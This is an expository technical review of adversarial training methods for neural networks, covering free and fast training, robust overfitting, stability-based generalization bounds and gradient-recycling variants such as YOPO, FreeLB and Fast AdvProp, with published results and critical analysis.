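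Whether fast training gives more robustness than free training depends on the test. Under PGD, the published CIFAR-10 networks had almost the same accuracy, 46.06% for fast training and 46.33% for free training, though the free-trained network was tested with fewer attack steps. Croce and Hein tested both with AutoAttack and measured 43.21% for fast training and 41.47% for free training. The fast-trained network did better despite being much smaller, but it was 2.8 points less accurate on clean images. Like the free-trained network, it was weaker against the targeted version of PGD, which lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points more than the version with the cross-entropy loss did.

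Network size also changed which method did better in the CIFAR-10 runs of Huang and colleagues. On a ResNet-18, fast training beat free training by 7 points against PGD-50. On a WideResNet-28-10 with the same settings, free training kept 43.80% accuracy and fast training fell to 0.00%.

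## The generalization gap of free training

A network trained with PGD does far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. This generalization gap is much wider than in ordinary training. In *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024), Cheng, Fu and Farnia argued that free training narrows the gap because it updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time. Their measurements show much smaller gaps, but most of the reduction comes from lower accuracy on the training images.

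### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Ordinary image classifiers can usually train for a very long time without getting worse on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained classifiers lose robust test accuracy if training continues too long. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked accuracy against PGD-10. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. They called this decline robust overfitting.

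The same thing happened on every dataset tested, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The final figures below are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline and reached lower peaks. Heavier data augmentation and penalties on large weights helped to varying degrees, but neither clearly beat early stopping. Extra unlabelled data sometimes did better, though the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

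Early stopping became standard largely because it changed how methods ranked. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes the network when an attack changes its output, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on PGD training. That figure came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%, while plain PGD training with early stopping reached 56.8%. They chose the best checkpoint by its test accuracy, which slightly inflates the result, and using a separate validation set avoids this problem.

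Free training seems to suffer less, since early stopping did nothing for it in Li and colleagues' runs.

### Algorithmic stability

Cheng and colleagues used a tool from learning theory called algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model changes when someone replaces one training example. Let S and S′ be two training sets that differ in a single image, and let θ_S and θ_S′ be the weights that the same procedure produces from each. The procedure is ρ-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every image x with label y,

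$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta_S, x+\delta, y) - \max_{\delta} L(\theta_{S'}, x+\delta, y)\right] \le \rho$$

The average is over the random choices made in training, such as the order of the images.

A stable procedure has a small generalization gap. Suppose one network is trained on S and a second on a copy of S in which a fresh image replaces one image z. Then z is a training image for the first network and a test image for the second. The second network's loss on z minus the first's, averaged over all images and draws of the data, equals the expected generalization gap. Uniform stability limits the difference on any image to ρ, so the expected gap in the loss is at most ρ.

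*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares earlier bounds of this kind. For ordinary training, the bound grows like T^q/n, where T is the number of weight updates, n is the number of training images and q is between 0 and 1. Adversarial training adds a term that grows like T^q·ε. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, and longer training raises both. This matches the pattern of robust overfitting, though an upper bound can rise without the real gap rising.

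### Simultaneous updates before free training

The idea that simultaneous updates help came from work on general two-player training. In *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) compared gradient descent-ascent, which updates both players at once, with a method that solves the inner maximum completely before each step of the other player. They proved generalization bounds for both methods. The bounds favour gradient descent-ascent when the loss is curved enough for the inner player to have a single best answer and the two players use similar learning rates. They also experimented with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones.

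The result doesn't apply directly to adversarial training. A neural network's loss has many peaks in δ, so there is no single best perturbation. Free training also switches to different images every m updates, so the inner maximization keeps starting on a new problem. Cheng and colleagues, including Farnia, extended the analysis to cover both conditions.

### The two bounds

Cheng and colleagues analysed idealized versions of the two methods. For PGD training, they assumed that the trainer finds the exact worst-case perturbation for every image before each weight update. In their version of free training, the trainer replays each minibatch m times as usual, but starts each new minibatch from fresh random perturbations.

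The analysis assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly. G limits how fast the loss changes overall, G_θ limits how fast it changes with the weights alone, and β limits how fast its gradients change. The learning rate must shrink at least as fast as c/t, where t counts the weight updates. The budget limits the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, or total length, instead of the largest change to any pixel. For free training, the analysis also assumes that the pixel gradient of an image is never shorter than 1/ψ.

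With minibatches of b images, the bound for exact adversarial training is

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{b}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)\left(\frac{2G_\theta c}{b}\,(\varepsilon\beta n + G)\right)^{\frac{1}{\lambda+1}} T^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}}, \qquad \lambda = \beta c$$

and the bound for free training, with a perturbation step α times the budget, is

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{b}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right)\left(\frac{2GG_\theta\,\mu}{b\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{\mu+1}} \left(\frac{T}{m}\right)^{\frac{\mu}{\mu+1}}, \qquad \mu = \beta c\left(1+\frac{\beta c}{m}+\alpha\varepsilon\psi\beta\right)^{m-1}$$

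The important difference is that only the first bound contains the term εβn, whose factor of n partly cancels the 1/n in front. If the number of epochs stays fixed, so that T grows in proportion to n, the first bound levels off at a constant as n grows, while the second shrinks towards zero like n^(−1/(μ+1)).

The term comes from comparing two networks as they train on S and S′. Most minibatches are the same for both. In exact training, each network gets its own worst-case perturbation for each image. A slight change in the loss can move the maximum somewhere else, so the proof has to allow for the two perturbations being 2ε apart, at opposite ends of the budget. This pushes the weights further apart at nearly every update, even when the minibatch doesn't contain the replaced image. In free training, both networks start from the same random perturbation, and a small difference in weights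 can cause only a small difference in the next step. The only lasting source of difference is then the replaced image, which appears in a fraction b/n of minibatches.

### What the bounds can explain

The proof does not show that the benefit comes from updating the two players together. Cheng and colleagues also derived a bound for fast single-step training, which finishes its attack before it updates the weights. That bound also has no εβn term and shrinks with n in the same way. In the analysis, free and fast training both use an attack that takes a limited number of smooth steps from a common starting point. A PGD attack with a limited number of smooth steps would have the same property. The bound for PGD training is worse because it treats the attack as an exact maximum, which no trainer can compute.

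The size of the advantage depends on μ, which grows exponentially with the replay count. In their CIFAR runs, Cheng and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5 and found that the shortest pixel gradients had a length of around 0.001, so ψ is about 1,000. If β and c were both 1, a full-size step and m = 4 would make μ more than 100 million. The ratio of the two bounds improves with the number of updates T roughly as T^(−1/(μ+1)). For 78,200 updates (200 epochs on CIFAR-10), this factor would be about a third if μ were 9, but with μ at 100 million it differs from 1 by about one part in ten million.

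For such large values, the free bound approaches the number of passes through the training data, which is 50 for Free-4 in a run of this length. The loss is at most 1, so a bound of 50 doesn't constrain the gap. Nobody has measured β and c for these networks, and smaller values would tighten the bounds. As they stand, the bounds describe how the gap should change with more data but can't predict its size. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest on upper bounds, and suggest proving similar results for the actual gap in simpler models.

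### The measured gaps

Cheng and colleagues then measured the gap on four datasets, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet and a VGG-19 on SVHN. PGD training ran for 200 epochs and free training for 200/m, so both made the same number of weight updates. They tested every network with a PGD attack and did not use early stopping. The table gives the results at ε = 8 on the CIFAR sets.

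| Training | CIFAR-10, train | CIFAR-10, test | Gap | CIFAR-100, train | CIFAR-100, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 | 96.0% | 20.3% | 75.7 |
| Fast | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 | 70.3% | 17.3% | 53.0 |
| Free-2 | 37.9% | 28.2% | 9.7 | 36.9% | 15.0% | 21.9 |
| Free-4 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 | 52.9% | 22.4% | 30.5 |
| Free-6 | 58.8% | 47.2% | 11.6 | 43.2% | 24.5% | 18.7 |
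| Free-8 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 | 36.7% | 24.9% | 11.8 |
| Free-10 | 52.7% | 46.9% | 5.8 | 32.2% | 24.5% | 7.7 |

Compared with PGD training, Free-8 cut the generalization gap by 44 points on CIFAR-10 and raised robust test accuracy by 4.5 points. On SVHN, Free-6 cut the gap from 50.1 points to 16.7 and raised robust test accuracy from 38.8% to 47.1%. The advantage held against Square Attack and adversarial images made for a different network, neither of which uses the network's own gradients, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation.

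Fast training is a problem for the theory. Its bound shrinks with n at least as quickly as free training's, but its measured gap was much closer to that of PGD training. One difference is that fast training went through the data 200 times and Free-8 only 25 times.

Results on Tiny ImageNet, tested at ε = 4, were similar. Although Free-4 updated the weights and the perturbation together, it reached 99.8% robust accuracy on the training images and 14.5% on the test images. This gap of 85.3 points was close to the 86.1 points for PGD training. The gap narrowed only at higher replay counts, when the network no longer fit the training set. For Free-10, training accuracy was 39.5% and the gap was 22.7 points.

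Cheng and colleagues also trained on subsets of 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR images. As the number of images grew, the generalization gap fell faster for free training than for PGD training, which agrees with the bounds. However, they kept the number of updates fixed, so the amount of repetition changed along with the amount of data. Networks trained on 10,000 images used each image five times as often as those trained on the full set.

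### A smaller gap or a poorer fit

Free-8 narrowed the generalization gap mostly by lowering training accuracy rather than raising test accuracy. Lower training accuracy accounted for 39.5 of the 44 points removed from the gap on CIFAR-10, and for a slightly larger share on CIFAR-100. A smaller gap also didn't always mean a better network. Free-10 had a smaller gap than Free-8 but lower robust test accuracy on both datasets, and Free-2 had a smaller gap than Free-4 but was 18 points worse on CIFAR-10 test images.

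The gain on test images almost disappears in the ℓ2 results, which are the closest to the theory. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 34.4 points for PGD training and 8.9 for Free-8, but their robust test accuracies were 65.6% and 65.4%. Cheng and colleagues also built Free-TRADES, a version of TRADES that uses the free updates. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, it cut the gap from 35.3 to 11.4 points over five runs, but robust test accuracy fell from 50.4% to 49.8%. Against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-100, its robust test accuracy was 4.4 points higher than that of TRADES.

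The most telling numbers are in an appendix, where Cheng and colleagues report the networks as they stood at epoch 50. Next to the finished free-trained networks, the half-trained PGD network looks like this:

| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Robust accuracy, train | Robust accuracy, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-10, full run | 52.7% | 46.9% | 5.8 |
| 10-step PGD, stopped at epoch 50 | 53.7% | 47.1% | 6.6 |
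| Free-8, full run | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 |

The PGD network falls between the two free-trained networks in every column. When the methods fit the training images equally well, they have about the same gap and the same test accuracy. These are single runs, but they suggest that the gap depends mostly on how closely the network fits its training data, rather than on the training method. Free training is still faster, taking 200 nominal epochs compared with 550 for 50 epochs of 10-step PGD training.

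Cheng and colleagues point out that free training had a smaller generalization gap than PGD training throughout the run. At epoch 50 its gap was 1.6 points, but the free-trained network's robust test accuracy was only 35.4%, nearly 12 points below the PGD network's.

Stopping at epoch 50 is also too early for PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that its robust test accuracy peaks just after the learning rate drops at epoch 100, 8.2 points above the final value. If Cheng and colleagues' PGD run had a similar peak, it would have reached about 52%, higher than every free-trained network in the table. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' early-stopped PGD network beat Free-8 by 8 points on CIFAR-10. Free training does better on test images mainly when the PGD run it is compared with has already overfitted.

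### Sign steps and the warm start

The theorem also leaves out two features of the 2019 algorithm. The first is the sign step. Under an ℓ2 budget, a full-size step is the pixel gradient rescaled to length ε, so a slightly different gradient gives a slightly different step, as long as the gradient isn't too short. Under the ℓ∞ budget of free training, each entry of the step is ε times the sign of the matching gradient entry. Suppose ε = 8 and one pixel's gradient is +0.00001 in one network and −0.00001 in the other. Starting from zero, its perturbation becomes 8 in the first network and −8 in the second. A minimum length for the whole gradient doesn't prevent this, because single entries can still be close to zero. The proof relies on small changes having small effects, so it doesn't apply to the sign step.

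The second is the warm start. In the proof, both networks begin each minibatch with the same random perturbation, which resets any difference between their perturbations to zero. In the original algorithm the perturbation carries over from the previous minibatch, and *SORA* (2026) still describes free training that way. The difference could then carry over too, and grow up to the limit of 2ε. A proof that allowed for this would probably need something like the εβn term again. In practice the change may matter little, since Shafahi and colleagues found about the same robustness with fresh random values.

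Cheng and colleagues' experiments at ε = 8 used sign steps, so they test one of the two features. But their free training started each minibatch from fresh noise, as in their theorem.

### The sign function as a cause of overfitting

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, put the sign function at the centre of their explanation for robust overfitting. They define the expansiveness of an attack as the largest ratio between the change in its perturbation and the change in the weights that caused it, ignoring weight changes below some small size c:

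$$q_c(\pi) = \sup_{\|\theta-\theta'\|>c} \frac{\|\pi(x;y,\theta)-\pi(x;y,\theta')\|}{\|\theta-\theta'\|}$$

Here π(x; y, θ) is the attacked image, and the supremum also runs over all images. Their bound on the generalization gap depends on the expansiveness of the training and testing attacks. If the testing attack changes smoothly with the weights, the bound shrinks like 1/n. For PGD with the sign function, they could only show that the bound approaches a constant, which grows with ε and the number of pixels. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of weight updates, so it is too loose to give a useful figure for a real training run.

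To test the explanation, Tian and Mao replaced the sign in 10-step PGD training with tanh(γx), a smooth curve that approaches the sign function as γ grows. With γ = 100,000, training showed the usual robust overfitting. With γ = 10, the test error no longer rose after the learning rate dropped. Smaller values of γ gave smaller gaps and better clean accuracy.

The smoother attacks were weaker, though, and networks trained on them could still fail against PGD with the sign function, even on their own training images. Training on the raw gradient, without sign or tanh, kept the generalization gap small throughout but left the networks very vulnerable to sign-based PGD. Free training involved the same tradeoff, since its smaller gap came mostly from a poorer fit to the attacked training images.

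They also tried a family of steps that includes the rescaled gradient in Cheng and colleagues' theorem. Nearly all of them, including the rescaled gradient, led to overfitting, with gaps above 30 points. A smoother step is evidently not enough to prevent overfitting when the attack has ten steps and training runs to the end.

Tian and Mao did not test free training, and their theorem doesn't cover it, because they assume the perturbation depends only on the current weights. In free training it also depends on the weights at earlier replays. Free training uses sign steps of the full size ε, four times as large as the steps in Tian and Mao's PGD runs. If the sign function alone determined the generalization gap, Free-8 should have overfitted about as badly as PGD training. Its fewer passes over the data and weaker fit to the training set better explain why it didn't.

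Xiao and colleagues kept PGD-style training but changed the optimizer. They added a second copy of the weights that slowly follows the first, and a penalty that keeps the two close. They proved that this removes the term in the generalization bound that doesn't shrink with more data, and it reduced robust overfitting in their experiments.

The closest later analysis, *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025), covers a different setting, adversarial training spread over a network of cooperating machines. For convex losses, its bound on the generalization gap grows with both the perturbation size and the number of training steps. The paper checks the bound on logistic regression, a far simpler model than the image classifiers here.

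## Methods that reuse the gradient in other ways

Besides recycling gradients, free training updates the weights after every pass and carries the leftover perturbation over to the next images. Gradient recycling does not require either of these choices. From 2019 on, other researchers kept the double use of the backward pass and changed the rest, to save more time or to improve accuracy on unaltered inputs.

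### YOPO and the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, developed their method, YOPO, at about the same time as free training. It relies on the fact that the perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. Write f₀ for the first layer and p for the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient is

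$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta)$$

Computing p takes a full forward-backward pass, but the second factor needs only the first layer. The trainer therefore computes p once, holds it fixed, and takes n attack steps that each recompute only the first layer's part. YOPO-m-n repeats this m times per minibatch, recomputing p each time, so it takes m × n attack steps with m full passes.

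Zhang and colleagues justified the shortcut with optimal control theory, which studies how to steer a system over time. They treated the layers as successive time steps in a game between the network and the attacker. The conditions for an optimal solution directly link the perturbation only to the first layer's weights.

Every full pass also gives a weight gradient. YOPO adds up the m weight gradients and updates the weights once, after the last pass. Zhang and colleagues wrote that Free-m is essentially YOPO-m-1 without this delay. They delayed the update because they thought momentum, a running average of past gradients that smooths training, should build up across different minibatches. They warned that building it up over several versions of the same images would cause serious overfitting. That warning has not held for free training, which Cheng and colleagues later found to overfit much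 less than PGD training run to the end.

The methods divide their work on one minibatch as follows:

| | Free-8 | YOPO-5-3 | 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full forward-backward passes | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Attack steps | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Weight updates | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer WideResNet.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Minutes |
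|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.03% | 0.00% | 233 |
| 5-step PGD | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| 10-step PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free-8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 matched 10-step PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. It was also one point more robust than Free-8 and took about 30% less time. That lead in robustness disappeared when Shafahi and colleagues ran free training on a matching network with m = 10 and reached 48.03%, within 0.05 points of YOPO-5-3. This is a tie, since repeated runs of Free-8 varied by about 0.2 points.

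The time saving is harder to judge because Zhang and colleagues ran free training with the official TensorFlow code and YOPO with their own, so software may explain part of the difference. In their tests, Free-8 also took 2.9 times as long as ordinary training, but in the 2019 free training paper it took almost the same time.

On a PreAct ResNet-18, YOPO-5-3 had 44.72% accuracy against PGD-20, compared with 41.61% for 10-step PGD training. On MNIST, YOPO-5-10 reached 96.27% robust accuracy, close to the 96.56% of 40-step PGD training, in about a fifth of the time. Combining YOPO with TRADES cut training time on the ResNet-18 from 633 minutes to 259 and improved both clean and robust accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

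### Why the extra first-layer steps may add little

YOPO-3-5 and YOPO-5-3 both take 15 attack steps, but YOPO-5-3 was nearly 5 points more robust. If first-layer steps were good substitutes for full ones, the two should have been closer in robustness.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gave a reason. The first layer in the CIFAR networks of Zhang and colleagues is a convolution, which is linear, so its derivative is the same wherever the perturbation is. Since p is also frozen, the pixel gradient can't change between full passes. Each pixel therefore moves in the same direction in all n steps, which is the same as taking one step n times as large.

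The step size was 2, so YOPO-5-3 in effect took five steps of size 6, and YOPO-3-5 took three steps of size 10. Any method can take larger steps without extra computation, and free training already uses steps of size 8 at the usual CIFAR budget. On these networks, YOPO-5-3 is therefore something like free training with five replays, slightly smaller steps and one delayed weight update. Since the two methods are so similar, their nearly equal robustness is to be expected.

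### FreeLB: one update after K steps

Zhu and colleagues, including Tom Goldstein, who had worked on "Adversarial Training for Free!", used gradient recycling to make language models more accurate on ordinary text. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but earlier work had found that it could raise accuracy on ordinary text. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, but a language model first turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, its embedding, and training can shift those numbers slightly. The shifted embeddings usually match no real word, so an attacker couldn't produce them by editing the text.

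For a minibatch with embeddings X and labels y, FreeLB starts from a fresh random perturbation δ₀ and a gradient total g₀ = 0. It then repeats two calculations for t = 1 to K, both from the same backward pass:

$$g_t = g_{t-1} + \frac{1}{K}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, X+\delta_{t-1}, y)$$

$$\delta_t = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L(\theta, X+\delta_{t-1}, y)}{\|\nabla_\delta L(\theta, X+\delta_{t-1}, y)\|}\right)$$

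Π moves the perturbation back to the nearest point within the budget, which here limits the perturbation's total length rather than its largest entry. After K steps, the trainer updates the weights once, θ ← θ − τ·g_K, where τ is the learning rate.

FreeLB keeps the weights fixed for all K steps, which avoids free training's outdated gradients. Zhu and colleagues called this the stale gradient problem and expected it to be worse with large steps. Shafahi and colleagues had measured little staleness after three replays, but Zhu and colleagues used only three steps in their detailed comparisons, so staleness could have mattered more there.

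FreeLB keeps the weights fixed for K passes and then makes one update, so it gives up free training's main reduction in computation. A run with the usual number of updates needs K times the usual computation, only one pass per update less than K-step PGD training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the overhead was still significant, and they applied FreeLB only to fine-tuning, a short final stage in which an already trained model learns a particular task.

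The "free" in FreeLB refers to the extra training data, and "LB" stands for "large batch". PGD training learns only from the final perturbed input, while FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all K passes, as if the minibatch were K times as large. With K = 3, it learns from three versions of each sentence: one with random noise, one with a one-step perturbation and one with a two-step perturbation. As in free training, the perturbation from the last step is never used on the same input, but FreeLB discards it.

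### FreeLB's results on language tasks

Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each pass, so each attack step would target a different network from the one before. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by keeping the same parts switched off for all K steps. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the median accuracy over five runs was 85.61% with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.14% with FreeLB and changing dropout, and 88.13% with FreeLB and fixed dropout. The last two figures differ by less than the spread between runs, but fixed dropout was also better on the other two tasks they checked.

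They tested the language models BERT-base and RoBERTa-large on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. They also tested RoBERTa-large on the question-answering sets ARC, which contains school science questions, and CommonsenseQA.

| Test | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, overall score | BERT-base | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| GLUE, overall score | RoBERTa-large | 88.5 | 88.8 |
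| ARC-Easy | RoBERTa-large | 84.13% | 84.81% |
| ARC-Challenge | RoBERTa-large | 64.44% | 65.36% |
| CommonsenseQA, development set | RoBERTa-large | 77.56% | 78.81% |

The gains are small but consistent. The GLUE score of 88.8 came from combining seven fine-tuned networks for each task. On the CommonsenseQA test set, a single network gained only 0.1 points over the published RoBERTa result. With additional training datasets, FreeLB reached 85.44% on ARC-Easy and 67.75% on ARC-Challenge, above the best entries on the public leaderboards in 2019. Language models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are now of historical interest.

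With the same step size and number of steps, FreeLB beat both PGD and free training on the GLUE development sets. One of the five free training runs on RTE failed to converge, as did one PGD run on another task. FreeLB also beat YOPO on three GLUE tasks. To make that comparison fair, Zhu and colleagues ran YOPO's low-compute steps through the nonlinear first transformer block instead of a linear first layer. They also shrank YOPO's steps to keep the total movement equal, and the gap seemed to narrow when they left the steps at full size.

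To measure robustness, they ran a 2,000-step PGD attack on the embeddings and recorded how far the loss could rise near each input. The typical rise was smallest for FreeLB on all three tasks tested. Better robustness did not always mean better accuracy. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, the networks in this comparison scored 91.17% with FreeLB or PGD and 91.67% with ordinary fine-tuning.

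### Fast AdvProp and the trouble with batch normalization

*Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) also aims to improve accuracy on unattacked inputs, in this case images. It builds on AdvProp, a 2020 method that trains a network on clean images together with their adversarial versions. Clean and adversarial images produce internal signals with different statistics, so AdvProp gives each kind its own batch normalization layers, which rescale those signals. With a 5-step attack, AdvProp needs seven passes per image, five for the attack and one each to train on the clean and adversarial versions.

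Mei and colleagues cut the computation in stages. A one-step attack from a random start reduced the seven passes to three. They then attacked only 20% of the images and trained on the rest unaltered, which brought the average down to 1.2. Finally, they reused the gradient from the attack pass, so that the network also learned from the noisy images from which each attack starts, and shortened training from 105 epochs to 87. The run then took as much computation as ordinary training.

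Recycling the gradient required replacing AdvProp's targeted attack with a non-targeted one. A targeted attack computes its loss with a wrong label, so its weight gradient would train the network to predict that label.

At first the recycled runs were unstable and the loss became undefined. Batch normalization rescales signals by their mean and spread, which it computes from the current minibatch during training. At test time it uses running averages collected earlier. Attackers normally run a network in test mode, which doesn't affect the weights in an ordinary attack. A recycled attack pass also contributes to the weight update, however, so some of the gradients in that update came from a network that normalized differently from the one in the other passes. Mei and colleagues suspected that this inconsistency caused the instability, and they removed it by using minibatch statistics for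 the attack too.

After the repair, the network's accuracy on adversarial training images rose to 88.0%, well above its 73.3% on clean ones, although adversarial images should be harder. The attack pass and the training pass now used the same group of images, and the shared normalization statistics leaked information that let the network identify the adversarial ones. Shuffling the adversarial images across GPUs before the training pass fixed this, because each image was then normalized alongside different ones. Validation accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%.

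Mei and colleagues then corrected two remaining imbalances. An attacked image contributes two weight gradients, one from its noisy version and one from its adversarial version, so they halved the weight of each. The separate normalization layers also learned at different speeds, because 80% of the images went through one set and 20% through the other. The team rescaled the gradients to compensate. Each correction alone improved ImageNet accuracy by 0.15 points or less, but both together raised it from 76.20% to 76.53%.

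| ResNet-50 | Cost | ImageNet accuracy | Error on corrupted images | Accuracy on artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 76.2% | 58.5 | 36.3% |
| AdvProp, 5-step attack | 7× | 77.0% | 52.0 | 42.3% |
| AdvProp, 5-step attack, 15 epochs | 1× | 66.8% | 66.2 | 31.7% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% | 56.4 | 38.2% |

Fast AdvProp beat ordinary training on all three measures with the same amount of computation, but achieved less than half of AdvProp's improvement on each. It did better with a larger network, ResNet-152, raising ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points and lowering error on corrupted images by 2.5 points.

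Recycling accounts for only part of this. The version that attacked 20% of the images without recycling scored 76.6% on ImageNet and had an error of 56.8 on corrupted images, using 1.2× the training compute. Recycling therefore seems to have made up for training a sixth less, rather than improving accuracy itself. Unlike free training, Fast AdvProp did not depend on a nonzero starting perturbation. Without the random noise it still reached 76.46% on ImageNet, perhaps because most of its training images were clean and it did not have to withstand PGD.

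### Free training as a ready-made defence

Researchers still use the 2019 algorithm itself as a baseline for new fast methods. *SORA* lists three public implementations, two from the original group and one from Wong and colleagues. The algorithm also appeals to anyone who needs to train many robust networks, because it takes little compute.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 ImageNet architectures with free training (m = 4, ε = 2), the only form of adversarial training they used. They wanted to know how well attacks transfer, meaning how often an image that fools one network also fools another. When attacks transfer, an attacker who can't see inside a target can build the attack on a different network, called the surrogate.

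They made adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet images using four small surrogate architectures, each trained both ordinarily and with free training, and tested them on eight larger target architectures trained in the same two ways. The attack, MIG, averages gradients over versions of the image at increasing brightness, and its budget was ε = 16. Each figure below is the targets' average accuracy over the 32 surrogate-target pairs, so a lower figure means the attack transferred better.

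| Surrogate | Free-trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Free-trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Free-trained networks resisted attacks made on ordinary networks better than ordinary networks did, but they were very vulnerable to attacks made on each other. Attacks made on free-trained surrogates also worked better against ordinary targets than attacks made on ordinary surrogates. Awad and colleagues suggested that adversarial training makes networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so an attack on those parts works on many networks. Their evidence, maps of which pixels influenced a few networks, is suggestive but doesn't test this explanation. They warned that widespread adversarial training could give attackers better surrogates.

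Their conclusion is about adversarial training in general, but the experiment tested one method at one small perturbation budget. Attacks might transfer more or less strongly for networks trained with PGD, or at ε = 4 or 8, and the shared weakness could come partly from the shared training recipe. The attack budget was also eight times the training budget. A direct PGD-20 attack at ε = 5 had already reduced the free-trained ResNet-50 to 8.15% accuracy, so the 13.16% is weak evidence about whether such networks are safe within their training budget.

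The networks were also less robust than free training can produce. The ResNet-50 kept 31.49% accuracy against PGD-20 at ε = 2, while Shafahi and colleagues had reported 43.5% against PGD-10 with the same architecture, replay count and budget. Awad and colleagues used attack steps of 0.6 instead of 2, which may have made the training attacks too weak. They also used the loss on clean images to decide when to stop training the convolutional networks, which could favour less robust versions.

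### Attackers that persist between batches

Free training needs replays because each image has its own perturbation. It needs them less when the attacker's variables stay useful from one minibatch to the next. This is the case in two projects from 2026, neither of which attacks individual pixels.

*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) describes training a model to outline objects in images while small attack networks recolour and warp each image to make the task harder. A gradient reversal layer between the attack networks and the model leaves signals unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. One backward pass therefore provides the gradients to update both at once, the model to lower the loss and the attack networks to raise it. Because the attack networks' weights are shared across all images, plain descent-ascent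 is suitable and minibatch replays are unnecessary. Each iteration still needs two forward passes, one on the clean image and one on the altered image.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used a carried-over attack to study how a language model works. They split the weight matrices of a small model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. They wanted only a few pieces to matter for any given word, so that removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, would leave the output unchanged. Because testing every combination is impossible, they trained against an adversary that chooses how much of each supposedly unneeded piece to remove, aiming to change the output as much as possible. Without this adversary in training, an attacker could find removals that made the output worse than random.

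The adversary's choices carry over from one batch to the next, much as free training's perturbations do. Each word position in each batch position has its own values, and the next text in that batch position starts from them. The adversary takes three steps per batch, and the weights stay fixed during the first two, as in FreeLB. Those two steps only improve the attack, while the backward pass for the third also provides the gradient for training the pieces.

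Bushnaq and colleagues placed this scheme in the same broad family as efficient adversarial training methods that reuse perturbations, and called it efficient "but not principled". They worried that training might trap the adversary in a poor solution, making the attack look weaker than it should. They therefore evaluated the result with fresh attacks that ran for more steps and shared one set of removals across the whole batch, like a universal perturbation.

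The decomposed model withstood about 20 attack steps reasonably well, with a divergence of 0.83 from the original model's output. The divergence rose to 3.8 at 80 steps and 25 at 160. Bushnaq and colleagues did not aim for complete robustness, because an unrestricted adversary could exploit harmless noise in the model by tuning its removals to individual inputs. Still, the rise shows why a carried-over attack of three steps per batch is a poor measure of the robustness it produces.
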